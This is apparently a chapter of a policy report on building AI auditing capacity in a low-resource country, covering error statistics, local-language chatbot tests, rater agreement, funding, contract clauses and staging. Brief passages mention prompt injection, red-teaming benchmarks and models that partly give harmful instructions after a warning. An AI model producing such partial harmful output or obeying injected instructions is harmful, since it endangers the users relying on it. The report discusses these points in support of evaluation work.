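The auditors recommended warning hospitals that the system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, but the evidence for this is thin. The system missed one of the twelve deaths in that group, so catching one more patient would have brought the miss rate to zero. If anything, the low share of correct alerts suggests that the system raises too many alarms about young women. Among all patients under 60, it missed 5 of 64 deaths among women and 3 of 80 among men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

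An office would need about 113 deaths to measure a miss rate of around 8% to within five percentage points. At this hospital's death rate for young women, that means records of roughly 2,000 young women, over nine times as many as the auditors had. A small office can seldom get that many records from one hospital, but it can combine several years or several hospitals. It should also print the raw counts beside every percentage, as the Laura report did, so that readers can see how much one patient changes the result.

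### Looking for people missing from the data

The child-welfare developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. An official could find this by comparing a list of the people in the developers' data with a list of the people the system scores.

Other people are missing from both lists. Many migrant children had no national identity number, so the official records probably undercounted them. The model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children, although migrant children may well have been in more danger. To find gaps like this, the office needs an outside source, such as a census, a household survey or a charity that works with the group.

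Rare conditions cause a similar problem. The records mentioned a mother's substance abuse for only 0.3% of children, yet the model weighted it heavily. Eticas recommended removing such variables from the model and having staff handle those cases under written rules.

### Publishing the findings

Eticas delivered the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings six years later without naming the country. They assume the system is still running but don't know whether the ministry fixed anything. Outsiders can't check their account against the original report. The IDB, however, published the Laura audit in full, so anyone can recalculate its results.

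The law or the audit contract should therefore set the terms of publication before anyone knows the findings. The office could give the operator 30 days to correct factual errors, then publish the system's purpose, its prediction target, the cut-off, the error counts for each group, who is missing from the data and the operator's reply.

Aránguiz Villagrán would withhold information that could harm the people a system serves or disrupt the service, and suggests releasing a report on a weakness once the operator has fixed it. But evidence of discrimination should be public, so that the people affected can defend themselves.

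### A lighter assessment for new systems

An audit of this kind needs records of outcomes, which a new system doesn't have. For systems still in development, the German development agency GIZ and Eticas designed a much lighter assessment. *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes a first call of 30 to 45 minutes to choose the main issues. About two weeks later, the developers spend 90 to 120 minutes answering ten to twelve prepared questions, ideally with local experts and future users present. The assessors then set out who should fix what, and by when, in a report of three to five pages.

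Eticas and GIZ have carried out thirteen of these assessments across Africa and Asia Pacific since 2022. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda, cashew disease detection in Ghana and a government services chatbot in Kenya. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' personal details before releasing it. Both changes cost little to make before launch. A system giving farming advice in Kenya and India had good checks on its sources, but no organised defence against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and no plan for AI incidents.

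Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the assessors found risks worth fixing in every system. This is encouraging, but the assessors were judging their own work, and the developers had all agreed to take part. Whether a team acts on the advice depends on its commitment and resources. Martín Zamorano and colleagues state that the method is not an audit. It can reveal that nobody has thought about farmers without smartphones, but not how often the finished tool is wrong about them.

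If such an assessment takes 15 hours with preparation, the invented country's office could do five in slightly less time than one full audit. It could assess public systems this way before launch and keep the full audit for systems that already make decisions about people.

### Writing questions for a local-language chatbot

To test a chatbot that advises pregnant women, the office has to ask it questions and have fluent speakers judge the answers, because the chatbot has no cut-off to examine and its operator may never learn what happened to the women.

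Patients' real questions are the best starting point. Clinics can supply some, with personal details removed, and nurses can add emergencies that a chatbot must recognise. Speakers of the local language should write these as patients would type them, with slang, spelling mistakes and words from other languages. The office can then translate the questions into English to see whether the chatbot answers them better.

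Translating prompts from English into the local language is riskier. For *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Swahili speakers checked machine-translated prompts and found stiff, English-sounding phrases and invented words. The software had translated "mixed-race" literally instead of using the normal word, *chotara*. If a test has to start from English prompts, a second speaker of the local language should check every translation and rewrite any question that no local person would ask.

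Raters also need clear labels, such as "safe and useful", "harmless but useless" and "dangerous". Vij and colleagues found that models answering in Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Raters need written guidance on how to mark such answers. The guidance should also cover polite refusals, because in some languages a model may decline without saying no. The institutes in that exercise had to add a "not applicable" label partway through.

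### Raters and their agreement

Teams commonly use three native speakers per language. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project covering ten African languages, employed 30 raters, ten language coordinators and five other staff. Raters completed trial tasks before they started. When their agreement was low, the coordinators asked them to recheck their work without saying which answers were disputed, so that nobody could simply copy a colleague.

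*TukaBench* (2026), which tests whether people can trick models into unsafe answers in African languages, gives a guide to cost. For each of six languages, three speakers rated the same 250 answers at US$0.20 an answer, and the majority rating was used. The 750 ratings for each language therefore cost US$150, excluding the cost of writing and translating the prompts. At one answer a minute, the raters would have earned US$12 an hour, the rate that *BabelSafe* (2026) paid for similar work. Health advice takes longer to judge, so an office should pay by the hour.

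The office then has to check that the raters mean the same thing by "dangerous". A simple percentage can mislead when dangerous answers are rare. If two raters each mark 20 of 400 answers as dangerous, but agree on only four of them, they still agree on 92% of all answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call agreement substantial when kappa is at least 0.6.

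Raters can agree well when judging AI answers in African languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people marked 720 answers in each of Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English, and every kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) was above 0.6. They agreed completely on whether a model had refused. They agreed less often on quality, and even in English they disagreed about the helpfulness of nearly 10% of answers.

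Agreement can be low even when the raters are careful. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.13 for Kenyan data on extreme speech, from a project that had carefully recruited local fact-checkers. It attributes the low agreement more to the categories than to the raters. An office with a similar result should rewrite its definitions, with examples, and have the raters label a new batch.

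### How many questions to ask

To estimate a share p to within d either way with 95% confidence, the office needs about n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² questions. This number is largest when p = 0.5, where a margin of five percentage points requires 385 questions. Asking the same question ten times shows whether the chatbot is consistent, but doesn't count as ten questions.

Detecting rare dangerous answers takes more test questions. If none of n answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With no dangerous answers in 400, it could be 0.75%, or 75 in every 10,000. With none in 50, it could be about 6%. It therefore makes sense to test known emergencies separately, with many wordings of each, and to report those results on their own.

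A test with 400 questions is affordable for the invented country. The hours are assumptions, and everyone earns US$12 an hour.

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 400 questions, six minutes each | 40 | US$480 |
| Have a second speaker check them, three minutes each | 20 | US$240 |
| Mark 400 answers three times, two minutes each | 40 | US$480 |
| Train and coordinate the raters | 40 | US$480 |
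| **Total** | **140** | **US$1,680** |

The technical specialist might need another 20 hours to run the questions and analyse the results. A midwife should also review every answer that any rater calls dangerous, since fluent speakers may not know which symptoms are urgent.

A test without people is even cheaper, but its results are much weaker evidence. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used software to translate the prompts and mark the answers, which took about two hours on one ordinary computer. The software labelled 35 of 375 answers in five languages as unsafe, and none of 75 in English. But one of the most striking results, a 24% unsafe rate for one type of Yoruba prompt, came from six answers labelled unsafe that no Yoruba speaker had checked. An office could use such a test to decide which languages to examine first, but it shouldn't order a ministry to switch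 off a chatbot because of the results, especially as AI judges did poorly on Kiswahili in the international agent test.

The office should keep the questions, the answers and the means to run the test again. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that teams that designed a test but relied on others for computing, money or model access were at most partly independent. A regulator that tests through a free account from the supplier could lose the account after a bad result. It should pay for its own access or require the ministry that runs the chatbot to provide it. It should also keep some questions secret so that the supplier can't train the model to pass. When the supplier updates the model, the office can reuse the questions and pay only for new ratings and some coordination, which might cost US$600.

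## Finding the money and the leverage to require evaluation

An 80-hour review costs about US$2,500 in staff time at the invented country's average cost of US$50,000 per employee. All 30 priority reviews would cost US$75,000 a year, or 2.5% of the data protection office's budget. A 400-question chatbot test costs less than one review. These are small sums for a government, yet poorer countries have produced very few published audits.

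### Whether the gap is a funding problem

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think evaluators are scarce in these countries because nobody has to pay for their work. Each of their own projects happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to fund it. They estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at US$350 million to US$600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions, and know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Even the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for the projects it finances, doesn't mention AI. They argue that if these funders required evaluation and paid for it, people would learn to do it.

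Other fields offer some evidence that attaching conditions to money or publication can change practice. In 2003, banks adopted the Equator Principles, which make borrowers assess the environmental and social effects of their projects, and a profession of assessors grew up in countries that had none. In 2005, medical journal editors made registration a condition of publishing a trial, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. One of Dias's interviewees described a similar effect in AI, saying that the companies in poorer countries that have their systems checked mostly have international clients and do it because of laws such as the EU AI Act.

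The medical comparison makes an evaluation requirement look easier to meet than it is, because registering a trial only means filling in a form, and the researchers already knew how to run trials. A requirement can also fail where auditors are much easier to find than in lower-resource states. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so.

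They also describe weak institutions as their hardest constraint. A landslide warning doesn't help if nobody can get it to the village. In several projects, their most important findings were about agencies that lacked the staff or mandate to act on a system's output.

Both claims can be true, since one is about who tests a system and the other is about whether the system does any good. They conflict when a test finds a fault, because the same weak agency has to fix it. The child-welfare audit had a willing funder, and publishing it would have let outsiders see the system's faults. But the ministry would still have needed someone who could rebuild the model.

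Donor-led evaluation can also bypass the state. A development bank might hire a foreign firm that reports only to the bank, so the national regulator learns nothing and may not even get a copy of the report. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study of nine global funds, reports that indicators chosen by donors displaced local health targets in Liberia. This is one case from another field, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard are concerned enough about bypassing the state to insist that evaluation skills stay in the countries where the systems run.

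A development bank could test these positions against each other. It could require evaluation in a random half of its AI projects. In half of those, it could send the money and the report through the national regulator. Three years later, it would look at who did the audits, how many faults the agencies had fixed, and whether the regulators had audited anything without the bank's money.

If funding is the main obstacle, projects with the audit condition should get competent audits, increasingly from local firms. If state capacity is the main obstacle, agencies will leave most of the faults unfixed even if the audits are good. If bypassing the state is the main danger, regulators left out of the process will gain no skills, and testing will stop when the grant ends. Velasco and colleagues found no published research that systematically compares ways of financing AI capacity in low-income countries,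 so for now the claim that funding is the main obstacle rests mostly on analogies and the experience of a firm that sells audits.

The invented country could find US$75,000 quite easily, but a bigger budget would help only if the office could hire a second technical specialist and keep both.

### Where the money can come from

The national safety budgets in the table come from Dias, and the foundation and company pledges come from Velasco and colleagues and from Galdon Clavell and Magaard. Few of these sums are meant for regulators, so they show how much money each funder has, not how much an oversight body could expect to get.

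| Source | Scale | Predictability | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National budget | First allocations for AI trust and safety were about US$2 million in India and US$7 million in Brazil. Britain's institute received US$65 million in 2025. | Parliament usually renews it each year, but the money can arrive late | A government can cut the budget after losing a case |
| Registration fees | Kenya's data protection office raised about US$380,000, or 6% of its budget | Steady once firms are on the register | Low, though the office gains by registering harmless systems |
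| Charges on providers | The EU's fee on very large online platforms can reach 0.05% of worldwide net income | Steady if the law fixes the formula | Moderate, especially if a few firms pay most of it |
| Development banks | A share of the US$350 million to US$600 million a year | Lasts as long as the project | A bank may not want to embarrass a borrower, or itself |
| Philanthropy | Ten foundations pledged US$500 million over five years through Humanity AI. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced US$7.5 million for an AI hub. | Fixed terms, and priorities change | The donor may choose what gets tested |
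| AI companies | Google committed US$37 million to AI across Africa | The company decides | High, because a supplier helps pay the people who judge it |

Headline pledges can overstate the money available for oversight. African leaders proposed a US$60 billion AI fund in April 2025, but a proposal doesn't give regulators money to hire staff. Brazil's national AI plan commits about US$4.25 billion, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard say less than 0.5% of that, or under about US$21 million, is for oversight. Setting aside 2% of funders' yearly spending on AI for development would raise US$7 million to US$12 million for evaluation.

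Fees would give the invented country a modest but fairly safe income. Charging public bodies would mostly move money around the treasury, so suppose only private firms pay. A fee of US$200 on each of the 240 private high-risk systems would raise US$48,000. Charging the 12 lenders and three other private firms US$2,500 each to cover the cost of their reviews would add US$37,500. The total of US$85,500 would pay for one more employee and part of another. Parliament should set the amounts, so that the office can't raise its own income by reviewing firms more often.

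Velasco and colleagues studied how to pay for computing, data and algorithms, not regulators, and they describe their framework as untested. Three of their proposals are still useful here. No contributor should hold more than 20% of a fund's votes, donors should commit for three to five years at a time, and the fund should keep enough in reserve to cover 12 months of spending.

A national regulator has no donors' board, so the invented country could apply the 20% limit to money instead of votes. Its five-person AI unit costs US$250,000 a year, which would cap each outside donor's annual contribution at US$50,000. The unit could then keep running if any one donor withdrew. A full reserve would require another US$250,000, which the office would probably have to save over several years.

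The study also gives a reason to keep AI companies out of decisions about what to test. It reports that drug companies' seats on the board of Gavi, the global vaccine fund, kept price data opaque. Gavi's rule that an independent committee must first approve every grant is easier to recommend, because it protects against political pressure. A small office could get similar protection by having a commissioner with a fixed term choose which systems to test, using published criteria.

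### Putting evaluation into contracts, loans and grants

A government with no AI law can still set conditions when it buys a system, and a lender can set them when it finances one. According to Velasco and colleagues, the World Bank paid out loans for Aadhaar, India's digital identity scheme, only after the project met targets for data quality. A lender could also withhold payment until it receives an evaluation report. Tying the condition to payment seems to matter a great deal. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that compliance with rules on public access to research passed 80% once funders linked enforcement to grant payments.

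They would put similar terms in loans, grants, purchase contracts and national budgets, require more testing of systems with more power over people, and include the cost in the project's own budget. For the invented country, a clause might read:

> The supplier will allow an evaluator chosen by the data protection office to test the system before launch and once a year afterwards. It will provide the past scores, decisions and outcomes that the evaluator selects. The buyer will withhold 15% of the price until the office receives the first report. The office will publish each report after giving the supplier 30 days to correct factual errors. If the supplier changes the model, the cut-off or the training data, the evaluator may repeat the test. The supplier will bind its subcontractors to these terms.

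On a US$500,000 contract, the buyer would withhold US$75,000, enough to make delay expensive. But a supplier could still try to avoid the test. It might claim the records belong to the company that built the underlying model, which is why the clause covers subcontractors. It might label the whole report a trade secret, so the contract should list in advance what the office will publish. If the supplier could choose the evaluator, it might choose one who has never audited anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey of the field in which only 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

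A supplier could also delay the evaluation until the ministry depends on the system too much to switch it off. The contract should therefore forbid a launch before the first evaluation report. The easiest way around the clause is to offer a free pilot, which leaves the government no payment to withhold. The government should apply the same terms to pilots, gifts and usage credits. If the supplier doesn't comply, the government can then withhold permission to continue instead of the final payment.

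The buyer may be a bigger obstacle to evaluation than the supplier. A minister who has promised a new benefits system by the election has little reason to enforce a clause that could delay it. In the sketch, the office chooses the evaluator and receives the report directly, but the treasury should also withhold the last 15% of the payment until the office gives its confirmation.

Secrecy makes such clauses hard to check, because citizens who can't see a contract can't tell whether it requires a test or whether anyone did one. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) counts at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, and reports that many of the agreements remain largely hidden from the public.

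Some suppliers will raise their prices or leave a small market, and others may complain to their own governments. Dias points out that the EU's rules drew threats of tariffs, and that countries dependent on aid would find such pressure harder to resist. A contract clause would probably provoke less of this pressure than a law, because it applies only to companies that want the sale.

It also covers less, because 15 of the invented country's 30 priority systems belong to lenders and other private firms that the government doesn't buy from. A development bank could cover some of these systems by putting the same clause in its loans to local banks. The office needs its legal powers to cover the rest.

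### When an AI company offers help

On 22 September 2026, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It covers skills, research, public-sector applications, AI safety and evaluation, and uses in education and health, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Ministries and agencies can each develop their own programmes with the company under the declaration, and Kenyan law will govern any use of government data. Diarra reports in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (2026) that the declaration came with no money.

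Rwanda has a three-year agreement with the same company. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation says in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health* that government developers will get Anthropic's tools, training and technical support. The company will also support national health goals, including eliminating cervical cancer.

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed US$200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility, four times the size of OpenAI's January deal with the foundation (The Next Web, *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*). The foundation provides grants and designs programmes, while Anthropic provides usage credits and staff support (Quartz, 2026). The total also covers work in the United States. Credits are less flexible than cash because a health ministry can't use them to pay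 a nurse or buy another company's model.

Anthropic says it will also create benchmarks and evaluation frameworks to help governments and others understand how AI performs on healthcare tasks. It will work with health ministries on using data to plan staffing and supplies and to detect outbreaks. Both could help countries that lack these tools and skills. But the company would then supply the model, help the ministry use it and write some of the tests. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a generation of health and education projects could come to depend on one commercial model, judged by its maker's benchmarks, with an uncertain future once the subsidy ends.

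The partners have taken some steps against this. Anthropic plans to release datasets and benchmarks publicly, so others can check them and use them to test competing models. Janet Zhou of the Gates Foundation said the design responds to governments' worries about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty" (quoted in Vota, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding*). Vota welcomes the partnership's work on African language data but adds that nothing in Anthropic's stock market filings obliges anyone to spend money in a low-income country.

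Vota also describes how access can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off for all customers until 1 July. Older models stayed available, so most systems in use probably kept working. But a clinic that had to change models overnight would be relying on a system that nobody had tested with the new model.

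The conflict of interest can arise without bad intent. Officials who learned evaluation from a supplier may look for the faults it taught them to look for, and a ministry that depends on free credits may hesitate to publish a poor result. Anthropic has published findings that were awkward for a partner. Shortly before the signing, it reported that a pro-government operator in Kenya had used Claude to post fake grassroots content, according to Kagonye, in *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi*. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, also notes how close together the two events were. But a regulator's independence depends on whether the government will publish findings that are awkward for the company helping it.

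Rich states face the same conflict. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that Britain signed up Anthropic to help with public services in February 2025 while shifting its focus away from AI safety. But Britain has a separate institute to test models. In a smaller government, the same few people may handle both company deals and model testing. Philip Thigo, the envoy who witnessed Kenya's signing, had spoken for the country's AI safety initiative in a Capital FM Kenya report five days earlier.

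The invented country could let ministries accept such help but forbid its data protection office to do so. The office would give up very little, because it only needs to put a few hundred questions to one chatbot at a time. Dias reports that a broader academic comparison, of 30 models, cost US$38,001 in access fees for the closed ones. Ministries should publish their agreements, try at least one rival model on the same questions, and budget to pay full price once the credits run out.

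### Paying and keeping staff

Dias reports that skilled people leave poorer countries for higher pay and better career prospects, and Kenya's data protection office lists staff retention as a major risk. Neither gives the number of evaluators who leave or how much more pay would keep them. There is demand for their skills elsewhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance, with more than 12,500 employees. Some of that work can be done remotely, so a specialist might quit the regulator for one of these firms without moving abroad.

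The invented country can lose a year of reviews if its specialist leaves. Suppose the office takes six months to fill the post, and the new specialist works at half speed for another six. The office loses 1,200 technical hours, as many as the 30 priority reviews need. Hiring a contractor for those hours at US$100 an hour would cost US$120,000, or US$95,000 after subtracting what the office saves while the post is empty.

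A pay supplement of US$20,000 a year would cost US$80,000 over four years. If it persuaded the specialist to stay for four years instead of two, it would prevent one such gap and save a little money. The office would gain much less if the specialist would have stayed anyway or leaves early despite the supplement. The US$48,000 from registration fees could fund the supplement for two specialists, and is safer than a grant that might end after two years. Civil service pay rules may need an exception for technical posts, and lawyers in the same office may well ask why it doesn't cover them.

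Donors can unintentionally make it harder for regulators to keep staff. If a development bank starts hiring local evaluators at international rates, the regulator's only specialist may leave to work for it. The bank could reduce this risk by helping to pay for a second post at the regulator for as long as its project runs.

People also move from governments to the companies they once tested. Elizabeth Kelly, who signed the Kenyan declaration for Anthropic, was previously the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Such moves are often legitimate, and firms benefit from employees who understand regulation. But a specialist who hopes to work for a lender may be reluctant to report problems with its credit-scoring system.

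The office should require staff to declare job talks and hand over any case involving the prospective employer. It could also bar them for six months from joining a firm whose system they reviewed in the past year, and pay part of their salary during those six months. In a country with few employers for such people, a longer or wider ban might deter good candidates from taking the job.

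## Building evaluation capacity in stages

The invented country's plan for 30 reviews a year assumes that its officials can already audit an AI system, but none of them has ever audited one. If parliament makes all 30 reviews compulsory from the first year, even an office with two specialists may sign reports on systems that nobody has tested properly.

### Why the order matters

*Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) tries to explain why many governments take part in development programmes for decades and still struggle to carry out their own policies. It describes two common patterns. In isomorphic mimicry, an organisation adopts the outward form of successful ones elsewhere, which hides the fact that it doesn't do their work. In premature load bearing, a weak organisation gets tasks that are too complex, too soon. It fails, and the failure makes later improvement harder.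 *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) attributes part of this damage to unrealistic expectations, which undercut local learning and make a reform lose its legitimacy and political supporters.

Medicines regulation has clear examples of agencies that exist but do not or cannot do their job. Nearly every African country has a medicines authority, or a unit that does some of the same work. But *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* (Vandy, Samai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 World Bank review in which Angola had registered no medicines, Libya's registration process was inactive, and no law in Lesotho set out the authority's powers.

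An AI office could easily do likewise, acquiring a statute, a website and a seat at international meetings before it has tested anything. Kenya's bill also risked premature load bearing, because it gave sixteen functions to a commissioner who had no staff.

The theory is better as a warning than as a forecast. Pritchett and colleagues calculate that, at their current pace, countries such as Haiti and Liberia would need hundreds of years to match Singapore's administration. This calculation assumes past trends continue, and it applies to whole states. A single agency can improve much faster. One of their case studies covers public financial management in Mozambique, whose medicines regulator earned the second-highest of WHO's four ratings in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026).

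Pritchett and colleagues also accept that copying works for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines. Some parts of AI oversight can be copied too. For example, an office can borrow the method for counting a credit scorer's errors, because the arithmetic is the same in every country. But getting a ministry to repair a faulty benefits system depends on that ministry's staff and politics, which a foreign template can't provide.

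Building slowly, however, leaves people exposed to faulty systems in the meantime. An audit team that will be ready in five years does not help a borrower whom a faulty credit scorer rejects this year. Parliament can reduce this harm with duties that need little from the regulator. It can require ministries to list their systems, tell people when software helped decide their case, and name an official who can overturn the decision. It can also ban a use, such as facial recognition without a court order, and enforcing the ban does not require measuring the software's accuracy.

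A duty to keep records is especially useful early on. If lenders start saving every score, decision and repayment now, the office will have several years of data when it is ready to audit them. These duties still don't fully protect people, because someone who knows that software rejected them may have no way to find out that the decision was wrong.

### How medicines regulators climb

Many poorer countries have used a WHO scale that places a country's medicines regulatory system on one of four levels. *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by WHO staff, explains how WHO assigns a level.

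| Level | What it means | Countries, around the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 99 |
| 2 | The system is developing and partly performs its essential functions | 45 |
| 3 | The system is stable, works well and fits together | 50, including those at level 4 |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving | Included above |

The tool covers the national system as a whole and eight functions, such as authorising medicines, inspecting factories and testing samples. It divides these into 268 items, and assessors mark each on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". A country's overall level is that of its weakest function, so one function at level 2 keeps the country at level 2 even if the rest are at level 3.

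A regulator first assesses itself, and a team of international experts then checks the result. The experts can watch a real inspection, which makes it harder for a regulator to pass on paperwork alone. Most regulators stop before this outside check. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reports that 45 of its member states had assessed themselves, but only 15 had gone through the formal process.

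The 2019 counts are partly estimates, because only 26 countries had completed a formal assessment by then and WHO judged the others from older evidence. Worldwide progress since then has been slow. WHO (2026) reports that 70% of countries still have weak or inadequate systems for medicines and vaccines, which suggests the share at level 3 or 4 has risen from 26% to about 30%.

Some African regulators have advanced faster. Tanzania's was the first on the continent with a confirmed level 3, and Mozambique's was the tenth. WHO assessed Tanzania's regulator in the first half of 2018, asked for changes, and confirmed the level that December, but the regulator had already spent several years improving. Zimbabwe's assessment began in 2021 and ended at level 3 in May 2024, as allAfrica reported. According to *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe* (Manyasi, 2026), the country reached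 level 4 in July 2026, the first in Africa and the fourth in the world. Singapore was the first country to reach level 4, in 2022. Its final assessment took ten days, after what *From benchmarking to global leadership* describes as a multi-year effort.

All of these countries started with a working regulator, so an AI office that starts from nothing should expect to take longer. A good rating also doesn't mean that a regulator has enough staff. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) studied six regulators at level 3 and found their staffing inadequate for their legal duties. Staff numbers ranged from 1.76 per million people in Tanzania to 30 in Egypt. At those ratios, the invented country would have between 26 and 450 people regulating medicines, compared with four for AI. People from all six regulators co-wrote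 the study. They know the workload well but also have a reason to ask for more staff.

Regulators also have an incentive to reach a higher level. *Worldwide Assessment of Low- and Middle-Income Countries' Regulatory Preparedness* explains that countries that make vaccines can apply for WHO prequalification, which opens the way to international buyers, only if they are at level 3 or 4. There is no comparable reward for countries that do good AI audits.

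A rating can go out of date, so WHO normally repeats the assessment every three years, according to HealthTimes. South Africa's regulator, which reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, announced in August 2026 that it had kept that level and made progress in several functions (SAHPRA, 2026). The assessors also need stable funding. In WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the department's director describes losing 35 experienced colleagues during a year of aid cuts.

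The weakest-function rule would suit AI evaluation and oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but would score badly because it can't order anyone to change a model. An office with strong powers and no testers would also score badly. In either case, a finance minister could tell from the result which function to fund next.

### Five stages for an AI office

The table adapts the idea to AI. All its figures are estimates for the invented country. The cost of each of the first four stages includes the work of earlier stages, but the cost of frontier testing is additional.

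| Stage | Staff | Yearly cost | Legal powers | Ready to move up when | Sign of moving too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register of public-sector systems, with incident reports | Half a post | US$35,000 | A cabinet order that binds ministries | A check against treasury payments finds nine in ten systems on the register | Ministries register systems but never report a fault |
| 2. Review of suppliers' documents and foreign results | One post, shared among several officials | US$60,000 | Rights to documents in public contracts, and the central bank's licensing powers | Two officials read the same file separately and find the same gaps | Reviews repeat the supplier's own wording |
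| 3. Audits with an outside partner | 1.3 posts, plus the partner | US$120,000 | Power to obtain past decisions and outcomes, and to share them in confidence | Officials repeat an audit alone and get the same error counts | No official can explain the partner's report to a judge |
| 4. In-house team with local-language tests | Five, including two specialists | US$270,000 | Power to order changes, stop a system and publish findings | Operators have fixed most faults, and testing has survived a resignation | Reviews stop when one person leaves |
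| 5. Contribution to frontier-model testing | A few weeks' work in a joint test, or at least ten specialists in a laboratory | US$10,000 for a joint test, or over US$2 million for a laboratory | Agreements with developers or foreign institutes, and protection for confidential results | No further stage | Officials travel to meetings while local audits fall behind |

The conditions for moving to the next stage depend on what the office has done, because an office that only imitates a working regulator can still adopt an audit manual. Someone outside the office should judge whether it has met the conditions. The country's auditor general could compare the register with treasury payments, and a neighbouring regulator could repeat one of the office's audits.

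Incident reports should include near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse noticed in time. A ministry may be more willing to report a fault that hurt nobody, and doing so gets officials used to reporting before something serious happens. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's frontier AI law with the EU AI Act that found no duty to report near misses.

Reading suppliers' documents teaches officials to spot missing tests before they have to run tests themselves. For example, they might notice that a supplier tested a hospital tool only on adults, although the hospital plans to use it on children. The supplier can answer questions about how the tool performs on children without sharing its code, and the hospital can wait for the answers before signing a contract.

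Officials should gradually take over the work during the partner audits. In the first audit, they could obtain the records and watch the partner calculate the errors. By the fourth, they should do the calculations while the partner checks them. A partner that wants repeat business has little reason to teach its client to do audits without it, so the contract should include a separate payment for training and require the partner to hand over its spreadsheets and code.

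### What the first three stages would cost

All the hours and prices below are assumptions. Staff time costs US$31.25 an hour, which is US$50,000 divided by 1,600 hours.

| Work | Staff hours a year (estimate) | Cost a year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| **Register and incident reports** | | |
| Keep 60 entries up to date, 2 hours each | 120 | US$3,750 |
| Visit 20 public bodies to find unlisted systems, 10 hours each | 200 | US$6,250 |
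| Handle 40 incident reports, 8 hours each | 320 | US$10,000 |
| Write forms and a yearly summary | 160 | US$5,000 |
| Run a public website | 0 | US$10,000 |
| *Subtotal* | *800* | *US$35,000* |
| **Documents and foreign results** | | |
| Review documents for 30 priority systems, 20 hours each | 600 | US$18,750 |
| Read foreign evaluations of four frontier models, 6 hours each | 24 | US$750 |
| Assess 24 notices of model changes, 2 hours each | 48 | US$1,500 |
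| Assess eight new public systems before launch, 15 hours each | 120 | US$3,750 |
| *Subtotal* | *792* | *US$24,750* |
| **Audits with a partner** | | |
| Officials' work on four audits, 120 hours each | 480 | US$15,000 |
| Partner's work, 100 hours per audit at US$100 an hour | 0 | US$40,000 |
| Secure computer and software | 0 | US$5,000 |
| *Subtotal* | *480* | *US$60,000* |
| **All three together** | **2,072** | **US$119,750** |

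The least certain figure is the number of incident reports. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The forty assumed for one country of 15 million people may look high by comparison because it includes small faults that ministries would report but newspapers would not cover. If ministries sent 200, handling them would take 1,600 hours, and the office would need another case officer or a quicker way to sort them.

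All three stages would cost about 4% of the data protection office's budget. Only US$55,000 of that is new spending, on the partner, the website and the computer, because the office already employs the officials. The officials would have 4,328 of their 6,400 hours left for complaints, guidance and other work. If every task took twice as long, they would have 2,256 hours left, and the partner's bill would double to US$80,000.

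An audit with a partner costs US$13,750, over five times as much as the US$2,500 review that an experienced team could do alone. The extra money buys training, so it is wasted if the officials who learn from the partner leave or if the office keeps hiring partners for years. At four audits a year, the office would need more than seven years to audit all 30 of its priority systems once.

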